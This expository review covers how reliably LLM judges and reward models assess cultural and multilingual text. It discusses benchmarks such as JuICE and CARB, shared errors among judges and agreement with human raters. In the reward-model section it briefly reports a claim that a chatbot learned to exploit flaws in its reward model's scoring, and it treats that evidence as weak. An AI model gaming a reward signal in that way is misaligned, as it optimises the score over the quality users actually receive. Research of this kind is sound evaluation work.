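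If a judge scores every story about 40 points too high, a developer can have community members score a sample to measure the error, then subtract 40 from the judge's scores. The correction has to be specific to each community, since GPT-5.5 scored Xichangana stories 36 points too high and Kikuyu stories 15 points too low. Subtracting the same amount from every score in a community doesn't change the order of its stories, so a poor ranking needs a different remedy.

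### Language competence and cultural competence

The story results can't be due to how well the judges read the language. The Luo, Hausa, Kikuyu and amaXhosa stories were all in English, yet correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.26 to 0.89. The Xichangana stories were in Portuguese, which is also widely represented online, but one rater complained that the stories used a verb form typical of Brazilians. A judge can correctly rate such a text as fluent and still fail to detect that it sounds foreign in Mozambique.

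Models show the same separation when they answer questions. Nguyen and colleagues translated riddles from five of the communities with the hardest riddles into English and tested five models on them. Translation raised accuracy from 22.1% to 32.4%, but the same models solved about 69% of riddles from communities whose languages are common online, so it closed only about a fifth of the gap. Translation may also have removed some clues, so the remaining gap may not be due only to missing cultural knowledge.

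Models can also perform differently on riddles from two communities that share a language. The 28 model set-ups solved an average of 46.3% of the riddles by Chinese speakers in Singapore and 28.5% of those in simplified Chinese from China. Each community wrote its own riddles, so the two sets may have differed in difficulty.

In the Igbo study, switching the questions from English to Igbo significantly lowered linguistic quality for five of eight models. Fidelity fell significantly for only one, mainly because most models' scores were already close to zero in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average fidelity score instead rose from 0.24 with English prompts to 0.78 when both the instructions and the question were in Igbo. Testing in English can therefore understate what a model knows about a culture and hide problems with the model's language.

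These comparisons concern models that answer questions, and a judge that is given the accepted answer needs less knowledge. Its agreement with native speakers seems to depend less on the language. Nguyen and colleagues calculated κ for a combined method that used the judges' verdict when they agreed and the human score when they didn't. κ was 0.92 for languages with the most web pages and 0.88 for those with the fewest. This method overstates the judges' agreement with people, because whenever the judges disagreed, it counted the answer as a match with the human score.

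Even so, κ for Swahili answers from Kenya could plausibly be below 0.6, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend that native speakers do extra checks on those answers. Swahili has far more text online than many of the languages on which the method did better, so the amount of text in a language is a poor predictor of where a judge will fail.

Another test checks whether a judge gives the same verdict when the same material appears in a different language. It needs no human scores, so it is useful where raters are hard to find. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a review of computational linguistics papers, warns that results can change with the language of the prompt and that judges often overrate performance in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. It cites work by Fu and Liu and by Akinode and colleagues in which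 judges were especially inconsistent in these languages.

The review found 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges, but only 33 used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings, and only one of those combined the verdicts of several judges. The search covered papers published up to November 2025, so most of the judges are older than those that scored the riddles and stories, and newer models may be more consistent.

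If a judge's verdicts on a text and its translation differ, at least one verdict is wrong, provided that the translation is accurate and the question has a single right answer. Matching verdicts may both be wrong, because a judge that misunderstands an Igbo burial custom may misunderstand it in the same way in both languages, and only someone who knows the custom would notice. A developer therefore needs ratings from each community whose culture the judge will assess, even when several communities share a language that the judge reads well.

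## Recognising culturally wrong or inappropriate text

A judge can check an explanation against a stated norm, but many of the faults local readers notice break no written norm. For example, a model might place a character in a coffee shop in a story set in Bangladesh. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong, because Bangladesh has coffee shops, but a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall, a *tong er dokan*. In a story set in Indonesia, a model might describe the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although it evokes funerals and ceremonies for Indonesian readers.

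Both examples come from *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark by researchers at KAIST in South Korea, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia. It tests whether LLM judges detect such faults in the kind of text people ask chatbots to write.

### Thin and thick errors

A thin error is a checkable mistake of fact or language. A thick error is a problem that a local reader notices in the text's connotation, fit or tone, or in the context it leaves out. The terms go back to the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, whose "thick description" interprets what people's actions mean within their culture. Qadri and colleagues applied the idea to AI output, and *JuICE* adapts their work into five categories of cultural error.

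| Category | Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | thin | A checkable fact is wrong | A bachelor's degree in environmental science at a university that doesn't offer one |
| Incoherence | thick | Real elements don't belong together | Making traditional snacks, in a list of farming activities at an educational garden |
| Specificity | thick | The text treats a custom as broader or narrower than it is | Equating religious activities with Islamic study, in a country that recognises six religions |
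| Connotation | thick | The text mishandles what something symbolises | Jasmine as "a harbinger of peace" in Indonesia |
| Missingness | thick | Essential context is absent | A fan holding a soda in a Seoul sports bar, where people watch big matches over chicken and beer |

Language errors can also be thin or thick. Using the Indonesian word for soybeans to mean soy milk is a thin error. Printing "Nailed It!" on a product for Korean exam candidates is a thick one, because the slang may not encourage them as intended.

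The categories overlap. The soda error could just as well count as incoherence, and when people sorted a sample of the errors, they agreed with one another only moderately (κ = 0.59). Comparisons between thin and thick errors are therefore more reliable than comparisons between single categories.

### How the benchmark works

The researchers built the data in four steps:

1. They wrote requests for stories, creative ideas and how-to advice about everyday life in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B answered in English and, for the three Asian countries, also in the national language. This gave 1,050 responses. Another model then corrected the grammar, so that slips would not dominate the results.
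2. Two native speakers, from a group of 44, independently marked the passages in each response that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong and explained why. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same.
3. The second native speaker checked every error that the first had marked, and vice versa. Both checked every error that a model had marked. An error stayed in the data only if everyone who checked it agreed.
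4. Gemini 3.1 Pro merged duplicates and sorted the errors into categories. The result was 7,470 errors, about seven per response, of which 40.5% were thick.

A judge then reads each response and marks the errors it finds. It will rarely mark exactly the same words as the reference, so the benchmark measures how much the two passages overlap:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{number of words in both passages}}{\text{number of words in either passage}}$$

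The judge gets credit if the overlap exceeds 0.2. The jasmine error covers nine words: "The scent of jasmine, typically a harbinger of peace". A judge that marks only the last four words gets credit, because the overlap is 4/9, or 0.44. A judge that marks only "jasmine" gets none, because the overlap is 1/9, or 0.11. A judge that marks a whole paragraph of 50 words also gets none, because the overlap is 9/50, or 0.18.

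The researchers chose 0.2 because it best matched a language model's judgments of whether two markings referred to the same problem. The match was good but imperfect (average F1 of 0.79), so a judge sometimes gets credit for marking the right words for the wrong reason.

### What the judges found and missed

The main test covered ten models. The table also gives results for a simpler task, in which the judge only marks whether a sentence contains an error.

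| Judge | Passages: precision | Passages: recall | Passages: F1 | Sentences: accuracy | Sentences: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 85% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 85% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 84% | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 85% | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 84% | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 78% | 0.40 |
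| gpt-oss-120b | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 79% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 82% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 53% | 0.34 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 78% | 0.17 |

The accuracy figures are a poor measure of how well models detect errors. Claude Opus 4.7's sentence-level precision and recall, for example, imply that about 183 of every 1,000 sentences contain an error. Opus flags about 58 of the 1,000, 44 of them correctly, and misses the other 139 sentences with errors. Its accuracy is still 85%, but a judge that flagged nothing would reach 82%.

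Recall depended strongly on the type of error. The ranges below cover the six judges with the highest F1 on passages.

| Type of error | Recall |
|---|---|
| Plain language mistakes (thin) | 0.36–0.72 |
| Cultural inaccuracy (thin) | 0.38–0.69 |
| Cultural connotation (thick) | 0.25–0.55 |
| Cultural specificity (thick) | 0.28–0.47 |
| Cultural missingness (thick) | 0.19–0.31 |

The low recall for missing context may partly reflect the task, since there are no words to mark when something is left out. But judges also did worst on missing context when they only had to say whether a sentence contained an error (0.10 to 0.31). Medical judges had similar trouble noticing what an answer left out. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a safety judge that was better at detecting appropriate content than missing warnings, even though its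 prompt asked about missing warnings. In one case it rated an English reply safe but the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning that the English also lacked. It also interpreted "cultural sensitivity" differently in the two languages.

The researchers also tested four models adapted to Korean or South-East Asian languages. None beat the best general models, even on responses in the languages it was adapted to.

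### Would a person do better?

An F1 of 0.51 is probably higher than one person would score against the same reference. The study doesn't report a human score, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Human annotators marked an average of 2.26 errors per response, and the people who checked these accepted about 1.7 of them. The finished data contain 7.1 errors per response, so one person's recall would be at most about a quarter. With a precision of about 0.76, that gives an F1 of roughly 0.37, below the scores of the five best judges.

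Gemini 3 Pro marked about 4.9 errors per response and GPT-5.1 about 3.3. Annotators agreed that most of these were errors, including many they hadn't spotted themselves. The results are therefore weak evidence that model judges find fewer errors than people do, but better evidence that they find different ones. Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, 39.1% of those that Gemini found and 24.0% of those that GPT-5.1 found.

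The researchers also scored the judges only on the errors that people had found. No judge caught more than 48% of these. The best F1 on this subset was 0.26, but this is too low because it counts a genuine error as a false alarm if only a model flagged it. The study doesn't report how often one annotator independently marked the same errors as the other, so there is no human figure to compare with the 48%.

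Requiring all annotators to agree probably removed more thick errors than thin ones. Annotators accepted 84% to 93% of the errors that models had marked, depending on the country and language, but only 64% to 87% of those another person had marked. The lowest figure, 64%, was for the United States, where about 70% of the errors people found were thick. An association that troubles only some readers is still a real feature of a culture, but the benchmark does not count it as an error.

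The readers were also a narrow group, recruited mainly through universities and the survey site Prolific. Eight of the ten Korean readers were under 25, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshi readers were men. Older or rural readers might object to different passages.

Language models helped build so much of the dataset that small differences between the top judges mean little. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest F1, also tidied the marked passages and assigned the categories. An earlier Gemini model and an earlier GPT model proposed many of the errors. Manual checks found few problems with the tidying and merging. But when only errors found by humans counted, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from fourth place on F1 to level with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

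### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A judge can miss the jasmine error because it never learned what the scent means in Indonesia, or because it learned this but fails to use it when reading a story. A better prompt can help only in the second case.

To test this, the researchers prompted Gemma 4 31B with definitions of the error categories and examples of each. In another version of the prompt, the examples contained only thin errors.

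| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 0.598 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| With examples of thin errors only | 0.580 | 0.339 | 0.426 |
| With definitions and examples of all categories | 0.521 | 0.385 | 0.441 |

Definitions and examples together raised recall by 6.8 percentage points on thick errors and 4.5 on thin ones. The overall F1 hardly changed, and it varied more between differently worded prompts. For every 1,000 errors in the data, Gemma originally flagged about 570 passages and got 340 right. With the full guidance it flagged about 740 and got 385 right, so only about a quarter of the extra flags were correct.

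Part of the gain therefore came from flagging more text, much as worked examples made the medical judges stricter. But that alone wouldn't explain why the gain was larger for thick errors than for thin ones, or why examples of thin errors lowered recall in four of the five thick categories. The guidance seems to have led Gemma to flag faults it could already recognise but had not been flagging. Recall on thick cultural errors also rose, by 10 to 12 points, in two Gemini models, but their precision fell enough to lower F1 slightly.

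Gemma's recall also suggests that it has some cultural knowledge it doesn't use. Recall was lowest on the American responses, at 20%, compared with 44% on responses in Bengali. Gemma's training data almost certainly contained far more about the United States than about Bangladesh, so a lack of cultural knowledge can't be the main reason for the low American score. The difference may have arisen because American responses contained a larger share of thick errors and American annotators disagreed more about what was wrong.

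The second result is that the 14 models, on average, found more of the thick errors in responses about Indonesia written in English than in those written in Indonesian. The gap was about 7 points, compared with about 3 points for thin errors. A model that knows what jasmine means to Indonesians should be able to use that knowledge in either language. However, the two sets contain different errors, so those in the Indonesian set may have been harder to find.

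Looking facts up doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers had a model extract the cultural claims in each response and check them online. Treating every unsupported claim as an error gave an F1 of 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search, lower than every judge in the table above. In more than 2,000 sentences, the annotators found something wrong even though the search had confirmed a claim. One response correctly described *han* as a Korean concept of collective grief, then used it as if it specifically meant mourning the dead.

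Checking a response against a single norm can also miss other errors. Of 210 responses to requests based on a documented custom, 98 respected the custom, but those 98 still contained an average of six errors each. GPT-5's good results at comparing explanations with a stated norm therefore don't show that it can find other errors in a text.

The later study *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) tested what happens when a judge receives the relevant knowledge along with the passages that need it. Models translated the subtitles of five Soviet comedies into English. The study focused on 71 lines from an audience poll that Russian speakers still quote as jokes. A native Russian speaker who had worked as a translator scored the translations of these lines without knowing which of six sets of instructions the translating model had received.

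Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same translations in two ways. The correlations below compare its ranking of the six sets of instructions with the human ranking, averaged over the films.

| What Sonnet judged | Translations by GPT-6 Sol | Translations by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole text, without notes | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| The 71 lines, with a human-approved explanation and translation of each | +0.80 | +0.73 |

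One set of instructions gave the translating model the approved translations, so a judge that has the same translations will naturally rank that set first. The correlations are still +0.67 and +0.52 without it.

The notes identified both where Sonnet should look and what mattered there. The whole-text score also averages a few jokes with thousands of ordinary lines. Zamaraeva and colleagues didn't test Sonnet on the 71 lines without the notes, so the improvement can't be credited to knowledge alone. The human evaluator had also approved the notes, which may have made agreement easier.

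The models sometimes failed to use cultural knowledge even when it was supplied. In one film, a drunk lecturer says that five stars are best, alluding to a grade of Soviet cognac. The approved translation made the allusion explicit, but Sonnet seldom marked down translations that lost it, and GPT-5 mini never did.

Models also had trouble writing such notes. When they searched the web, they found most of the famous lines, but their explanations helped translation less than the human-approved ones. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite a related finding by Yuan and colleagues that models could answer questions about a passage's cultural background but often failed to apply that knowledge when translating it. For a model acting as a judge, the difficulty may often be recognising that a passage calls for cultural knowledge. If the model never learned the custom, someone from the culture still has to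 explain it.

### Reward models and surface cues

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that tests how well reward models recognise culturally appropriate answers. It covers ten cultures, which it labels by language, and four areas: everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms. Each of its 8,576 items has a question and four answers, from which the reward model must pick the right one, so random guessing would score 25%.

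Strong language models wrote CARB's right answers using reference material about the culture in question. For the wrong answers, models used material about a different culture, such as American customs for a question about China. CARB therefore mostly tests whether a reward model can tell one culture's practices from another's. This is easier than finding an unmarked fault in a story, because the right answer is there for comparison.

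The best scores were 76.5% for Qwen3-235B and 75.9% for GPT-4.1, both ordinary language models prompted to judge. The best model trained only to output a score, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, reached 73.0%. Safety was the easiest area and values the hardest. The top score was 85.3% for German but only 70.4% for Arabic. Qwen3-235B also wrote some of the answers, so it may have favoured its own style.

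Students checked the answers by reading the source material and translations back into languages they knew, which is weaker than asking members of each culture. They agreed with one another only 72% of the time on whether the right answers were culturally appropriate. CARB scores still have some predictive value. When reward models picked the best of 16 chatbot answers to questions about culture, their CARB ranking correlated with the quality of their picks at 0.34 to 0.83, compared with 0.02 to 0.41 for their ranking on a benchmark of general skills translated into several languages.

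A reward model can pick the correct answer for a poor reason, such as a mention of the right country. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by editing correct answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures and measuring how the scores changed.

| Edit | Example | How a good judge's score should change |
|---|---|---|
| Change the cultural content | "value collectivism" becomes "value individualism" | a lot |
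| Remove the cultural label | "the Chinese" becomes "people" | little |
| Change the language | the Chinese answer appears in Spanish | little |
| Rephrase | same meaning in other words | little |

Zhang and colleagues ran this check on ten reward models. For three of the strongest, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, the change in content affected the score most. For the other seven, surface edits such as naming the right country or writing in the expected language affected the score more than getting the culture right. They conclude that most reward models rely on surface features, which fits the weaker models they tested but not the strongest.

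Some of the surface edits make an answer worse. A user who asks in Chinese usually wants a reply in Chinese, and removing "the Chinese" makes it less clear whom a statement describes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both points. For the five ordinary language models, they measured the probability that each model assigned to the answer rather than the verdict it would give as a judge. The two measures correlated only moderately, at 0.53 to 0.69 on CARB. A Spanish answer to a Chinese question is improbable regardless of what a model has learned about China, so the language edit may exaggerate the weakness of these models as judges.

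The content edit has a different problem. The original answer says that the Chinese value collectivism, which applies one trait to more than a billion people. *JuICE* would count some generalisations of this kind as specificity errors. A reward model could do well on CARB by giving higher scores to familiar stereotypes of a culture, and a chatbot trained on those scores would learn to repeat the stereotypes.

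Zhang and colleagues also trained a chatbot with Qwen2.5-7B as the reward model and report that it learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. The evidence for this is weak. If a chatbot is exploiting a reward model, its scores should rise while its real quality falls, but here the training scores peaked after about 100 steps and then fell too. Unstable training would explain that equally well. Training the reward model on cultural preferences looks more promising, since the small models in *CRISP* (2026) beat larger general ones. A later section covers this approach.

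A developer can run the editing check on any judge before relying on it. The developer takes texts that local readers have approved, changes a cultural detail in one copy and only the wording in another, then compares the scores. The wording change should barely affect the score. To test for thick errors, the cultural change has to be something like replacing the tea stall with a coffee shop, and a local reader has to confirm that the new version feels wrong.

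## Why judges agree with one another more than with people

Local readers are hard to find for many cultures, so a developer might ask several language models instead. Agreement among the models doesn't by itself show that their verdict is right, because they learn from much of the same text and go through similar training, and so may share a blind spot. Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from witnesses who have never met, because they are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently.

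### The optimistic reading

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, review earlier studies and conclude that well-prompted judges match or exceed the human ceiling on subjective tasks. Their own study rates how well 49 models give emotional support. They argue that people agree too little about such conversations (a correlation of about 0.45) to set a standard, so they rely partly on agreement among judges. The combined scores of five judges reached about 0.84, which they describe as at or above the human level.

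That figure measures agreement among the judges. On real support conversations, the judges' scores correlated with the participants' own ratings at only about 0.40, and correcting for the many tied ratings cut this by more than half. Huang and colleagues, who report these results, say that only a study with human raters using the same rubric could settle whether the judges measure what people mean by good support.

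### Giving the judge and the person the same target

Other favourable results compare a judge with the average of several raters, but compare each rater with a single colleague, which gives the judge an easier target. Suppose a judge correlates with single raters at $r$, and raters correlate with one another at $a$. The judge's correlation with the mean of $n$ raters is then

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{a+(1-a)/n}}$$

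*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three raters. The judges correlated with single raters at 0.418, and the raters correlated with one another at 0.474. The judges' correlation with the mean of all three raters was 0.519, as the formula predicts. The judges therefore seem to do worse than people when compared with single raters and better when compared with the mean, although the scores are the same in both cases.

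The mismatch can also make judges look worse than they are. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people and three LLM judges score legal reasoning. The judges agreed with one another much more closely on how comprehensive the reasoning was (Krippendorff's α of 0.41) than the people did (0.09). Each judge correlated with the people's average at only 0.16 to 0.33, and the study concludes that the judges follow a pattern of their own. But if people agree at 0.09, a fourth person should correlate with that average at only about 0.14. This estimate is rough because α isn't quite a correlation, but the judges probably matched the average at least as well as another person would.

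Whether a judge is compared with individual people or with their combined label matters less when people largely agree. For a checkable criterion, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a κ of 0.82 between a judge and the combined labels of five experts, and 0.87 among the experts. The combined label can't differ much from any one expert's, so the judge gains little from being compared with it, even though it is the easier target.

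### Three kinds of agreement

Mukherjee and colleagues recommend always reporting three figures together: how well judges agree with one another, how well they agree with people, and how well people agree with one another. Their study covers 42 judges, 27 of which they made by training or prompting three models in different ways.

The main results come from 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five judges (GPT-4, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) scored every answer on three criteria. Task quality is whether the answer meets the verifiable requirements of the question, linguistic acceptability is whether it reads naturally to a native speaker, and hallucination is whether it contains unsupported content.

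If judges and people were measuring the same quality, and differed only through unrelated random errors, the agreement between them would be the geometric mean of the other two figures:

$$r_{\text{judge–person}}=\sqrt{r_{\text{judge–judge}}\times r_{\text{person–person}}}$$

The last column of the table gives this expected value.

| Criterion | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person | Expected judge with person |
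|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The judges reached 83% of the expected value on task quality but only 58% on linguistic acceptability, even though they agreed with one another on acceptability exactly as well as people did. The judges must share something in their scoring that the human raters don't.

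Mukherjee and colleagues call task quality objective and the other two criteria subjective. "Subjective" is a doubtful label for hallucinations, since a reader could in principle check whether a claim has support. The clear difference between the criteria is that people agreed more about task quality.

In a second dataset, 14 judges, including GPT-5.5, scored medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Averaged over four criteria, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.18 with one another and 0.09 with people's scores. When they chose the better of two answers, agreement (κ) was 0.45 among judges and 0.13 between judges and people. The released data pool the human ratings without identifying the raters, so it is unclear how much more closely another person would have agreed with those ratings.

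### Correlation as an angle

A judge's scores for 1,000 answers can be treated as an arrow in a space with 1,000 dimensions, one for each answer. After subtracting the average from each list of scores, the correlation $r$ between two lists equals the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between their arrows:

$$r=\cos\theta$$

The angle between two lists of scores is 0° when they rank the items identically and one is an evenly stretched version of the other, 60° when their correlation is 0.5, and 90° when they are unrelated. If the correlation is $r$, one list explains $r^2$ of the variance in the other, so a correlation of 0.5 explains only 25%.

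The angle contains the same information as the correlation, but it makes clear why some corrections fail. Doubling every score's distance from the average lengthens the arrow without changing its direction. To turn the arrow towards the one for people's scores, a correction must change which answers score above or below others.

### What a larger jury can fix

Averaging several judges cancels their separate errors, so the result approaches the judgment they share. A large jury helps a lot if that shared judgment is close to people's, but much less otherwise.

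Mukherjee and colleagues measured this by holding out one rater and comparing both that rater and the judges with the mean of the other two. The last two columns are estimates, based on the correlations above, for the average of two people and for an unlimited number of similar judges.

| Criterion | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | One person | Two people (estimate) | Unlimited jury (estimate) |
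|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 55.5° | 51.2° | 56.4° | 50° | 48° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 71.2° | 67.6° | 64.4° | 58° | 65° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 69.1° | 65.5° | 63.8° | 58° | 61° |

On task quality, two judges together already did better than one person. On the other criteria, even five judges did worse than one person.

The data do not establish Mukherjee and colleagues' further conclusion that no jury of these judges, however large, would match one person on hallucinations or linguistic acceptability. They assumed that the gain from each extra judge keeps shrinking by a constant factor, but gains from averaging shrink more slowly. By the usual formula for averages, about eight such judges would match one person on hallucinations, and an unlimited jury would come close on linguistic acceptability. An unlimited jury would still do worse than the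 average of two people on both criteria, so adding a second human rater would help more than adding any number of judges like these.

### Shared errors

Where items have a correct label, researchers can measure directly how often judges make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority answer of 100 people. If $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, $k$ judges contain about as much independent evidence as

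$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

judges with unrelated errors. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391 = 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, far below the 99.99% expected of independent judges with the same accuracy. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two further datasets the best judge beat the jury by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. A jury can still be useful when there are no human labels, because Kohli needed them to identify the best judge, and a developer without them might pick a worse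 one.

Judges still share errors when they are stronger models or come from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge picked the right answer 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Strong models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company did. Strong and weak models shared few errors (a correlation of 0.07), and a mixed jury of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Yet the mixed jury's majority vote was right less often than that of the three strong models, at 91.5% against 93.3%, because the weak models made many more mistakes.

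Wrong reference labels could explain part of the correlation among strong judges. If 4% of the labels are wrong and every judge gives the true answer on those items, all the judges will appear to make the same mistakes. If each judge has an apparent error rate of 8% and its remaining errors are independent, the correlation between any two judges' errors will still be about 0.48. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed their results for ten weaker judges, but those judges make so many real mistakes that a few bad labels matter less.

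LLM judges also share errors in expert and cultural work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts that a different type of model gave on HealthBench and found that three LLM judges repeated 55.8% of them, against a baseline of 27.5%. This fits the earlier findings that the medical jury did not improve on its best member and that the two riddle judges shared a large portion of their errors.

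Ignoring shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. When ten judges compare two systems on 100 items, they produce 1,000 votes, but these votes are not all independent. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 items from one dataset and tested whether the difference was statistically significant. It was significant in 79% of samples when they treated every vote as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each item as one observation.

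### Approving more reliably than rejecting

Judges can also agree because they approve almost everything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school students. Experts had checked the feedback from six models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

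Two such judges would agree on about 90% of items even if their errors were unrelated, because both approve most feedback. A majority vote doesn't help, since most judges have to notice a fault before the jury rejects an item. The majority caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, and allowing any four of the 14 judges to reject an item raised this only to 30.9%. The models date from 2023 to 2025 and the study covers only one task, so the exact rates may not apply to current judges or to other tasks. However, newer judges are similarly lenient towards overconfident medical answers and poor Xichangana stories.

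### Compressed scores and what training changes

The judges in the Indian study used less of the scale than people did. On the three criteria with separate human raters, the spread of the judges' scores (the standard deviation) was 69% to 78% of a single person's. On the medical advice, the median judge's spread was 45% of the human spread.

The judges' narrow range of scores doesn't explain why they disagree with people about which answers are better. When Mukherjee and colleagues adjusted the judges' scores to match the distribution of people's scores, the angles on those three criteria changed by at most 0.13°. The judges' scores for task quality were the most compressed of the three, yet they matched people's ordering best. The narrow range does matter when a developer applies a pass mark, because few answers will score low enough to fail.

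Training on human judgments widened the spread of the models' scores but did little to align them with people's. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three open models on 5,683 human ratings of medical advice, then on 2,935 human choices between two answers. The spread of the models' scores rose from 32% to 108% of the human spread, but their correlation with people's scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. At most 3.5% of the change in the scores, measured by its squared size, moved them towards people's. For two of the models, 17% to 30% of the change exaggerated their existing rankings, and most of the rest reordered answers in ways unrelated to people's preferences.

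This is likely because a model can learn how often people give low scores much more easily than it can learn which answers deserve them. The raters may also have disagreed so much that no judge could have achieved a high correlation. The data don't include separate ratings from each person, so this remains possible. Training even reduced agreement on one criterion, completeness, from 0.13 to 0.08.

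### How far the findings extend

Only one of the criteria, task quality, is verifiable. The contrast between it and the other criteria held across all three topics, but other verifiable criteria might give different results. Three raters per answer are enough to compare a judge with a person, but too few to show the full range of opinion in a community. Two of the five judges, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, are several generations old.

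The results vary widely by language. The judges agreed with one another more than with people, by 0.227 in Bengali but by only 0.005 in Telugu. With 60 to 300 answers per language, some of this variation is probably due to chance. The small gap in Telugu also doesn't prove that the scores there are good, since there would be no gap if the judges agreed equally poorly with people and with one another.

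### Missing knowledge, different weights or noisy labels

Judges may lack information that the human raters have, or they may respond to the same features as people but weigh them differently. The human scores may also be so noisy that even a perfect judge couldn't match them. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their measurements which explanation is right.

Noise is a large part of the explanation, but not all of it. Even the combination of the five judges' scores that best predicted the three raters' average left just under 80% of the variation in that average unexplained on the two criteria classed as subjective. Judging by how well the raters agreed, about 37% of the variation is peculiar to those three people, so no judge could predict it. The remaining 42% or so reflects views that other raters would share and the judges missed. On task quality, the corresponding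 figure is about 28%. Kohli's result also counts against noise as the whole explanation, because the majority view of 100 people is a fairly stable label unless the vote is close.

In other data, noise in the human ratings makes judges look much worse than they are. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 151 people and three LLM judges rated how 25 models behave. Responsiveness means adapting to and engaging with the user, and deference means following instructions without offering a judgment. The table gives the correlation between people's and judges' average ratings of the models, and the reliability of the human averages. Dividing the correlation by the square root of this reliability estimates what the correlation would be without noise in the human averages.

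| Trait | Judges with people | Reliability of human averages | Corrected for human noise (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Responsiveness | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Boldness | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Deference | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

People agreed with one another most about the concrete traits, guardedness and verbosity, and so did the judges. But agreement between judges and people was almost as high for responsiveness, an abstract trait, as for guardedness. Only deference clearly differs from the other traits, and all these figures are uncertain because they are based on 25 models.

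Judges' ratings of verbosity correlated more strongly with word count (0.87) than people's did (0.44). Most of this gap may come from having too few human ratings, since correcting people's ratings for noise raises their correlation to about 0.79. Some of it may also arise because judges give more weight to length, while people consider whether the words were needed.

The evidence that judges and people weigh qualities differently is mostly anecdotal. In the medical data, a Kannada speaker asks how to complain about a local health centre that demands money for everything. Mukherjee and colleagues contrast detailed instructions for filing a complaint with what people wanted, which was an answer that recognised that the family depends on the centre and may fear retaliation. They describe the judges as rewarding medical completeness and people as caring more about cost, access and reassurance.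 But they picked their examples by hand and didn't measure how much either group weighed each quality.

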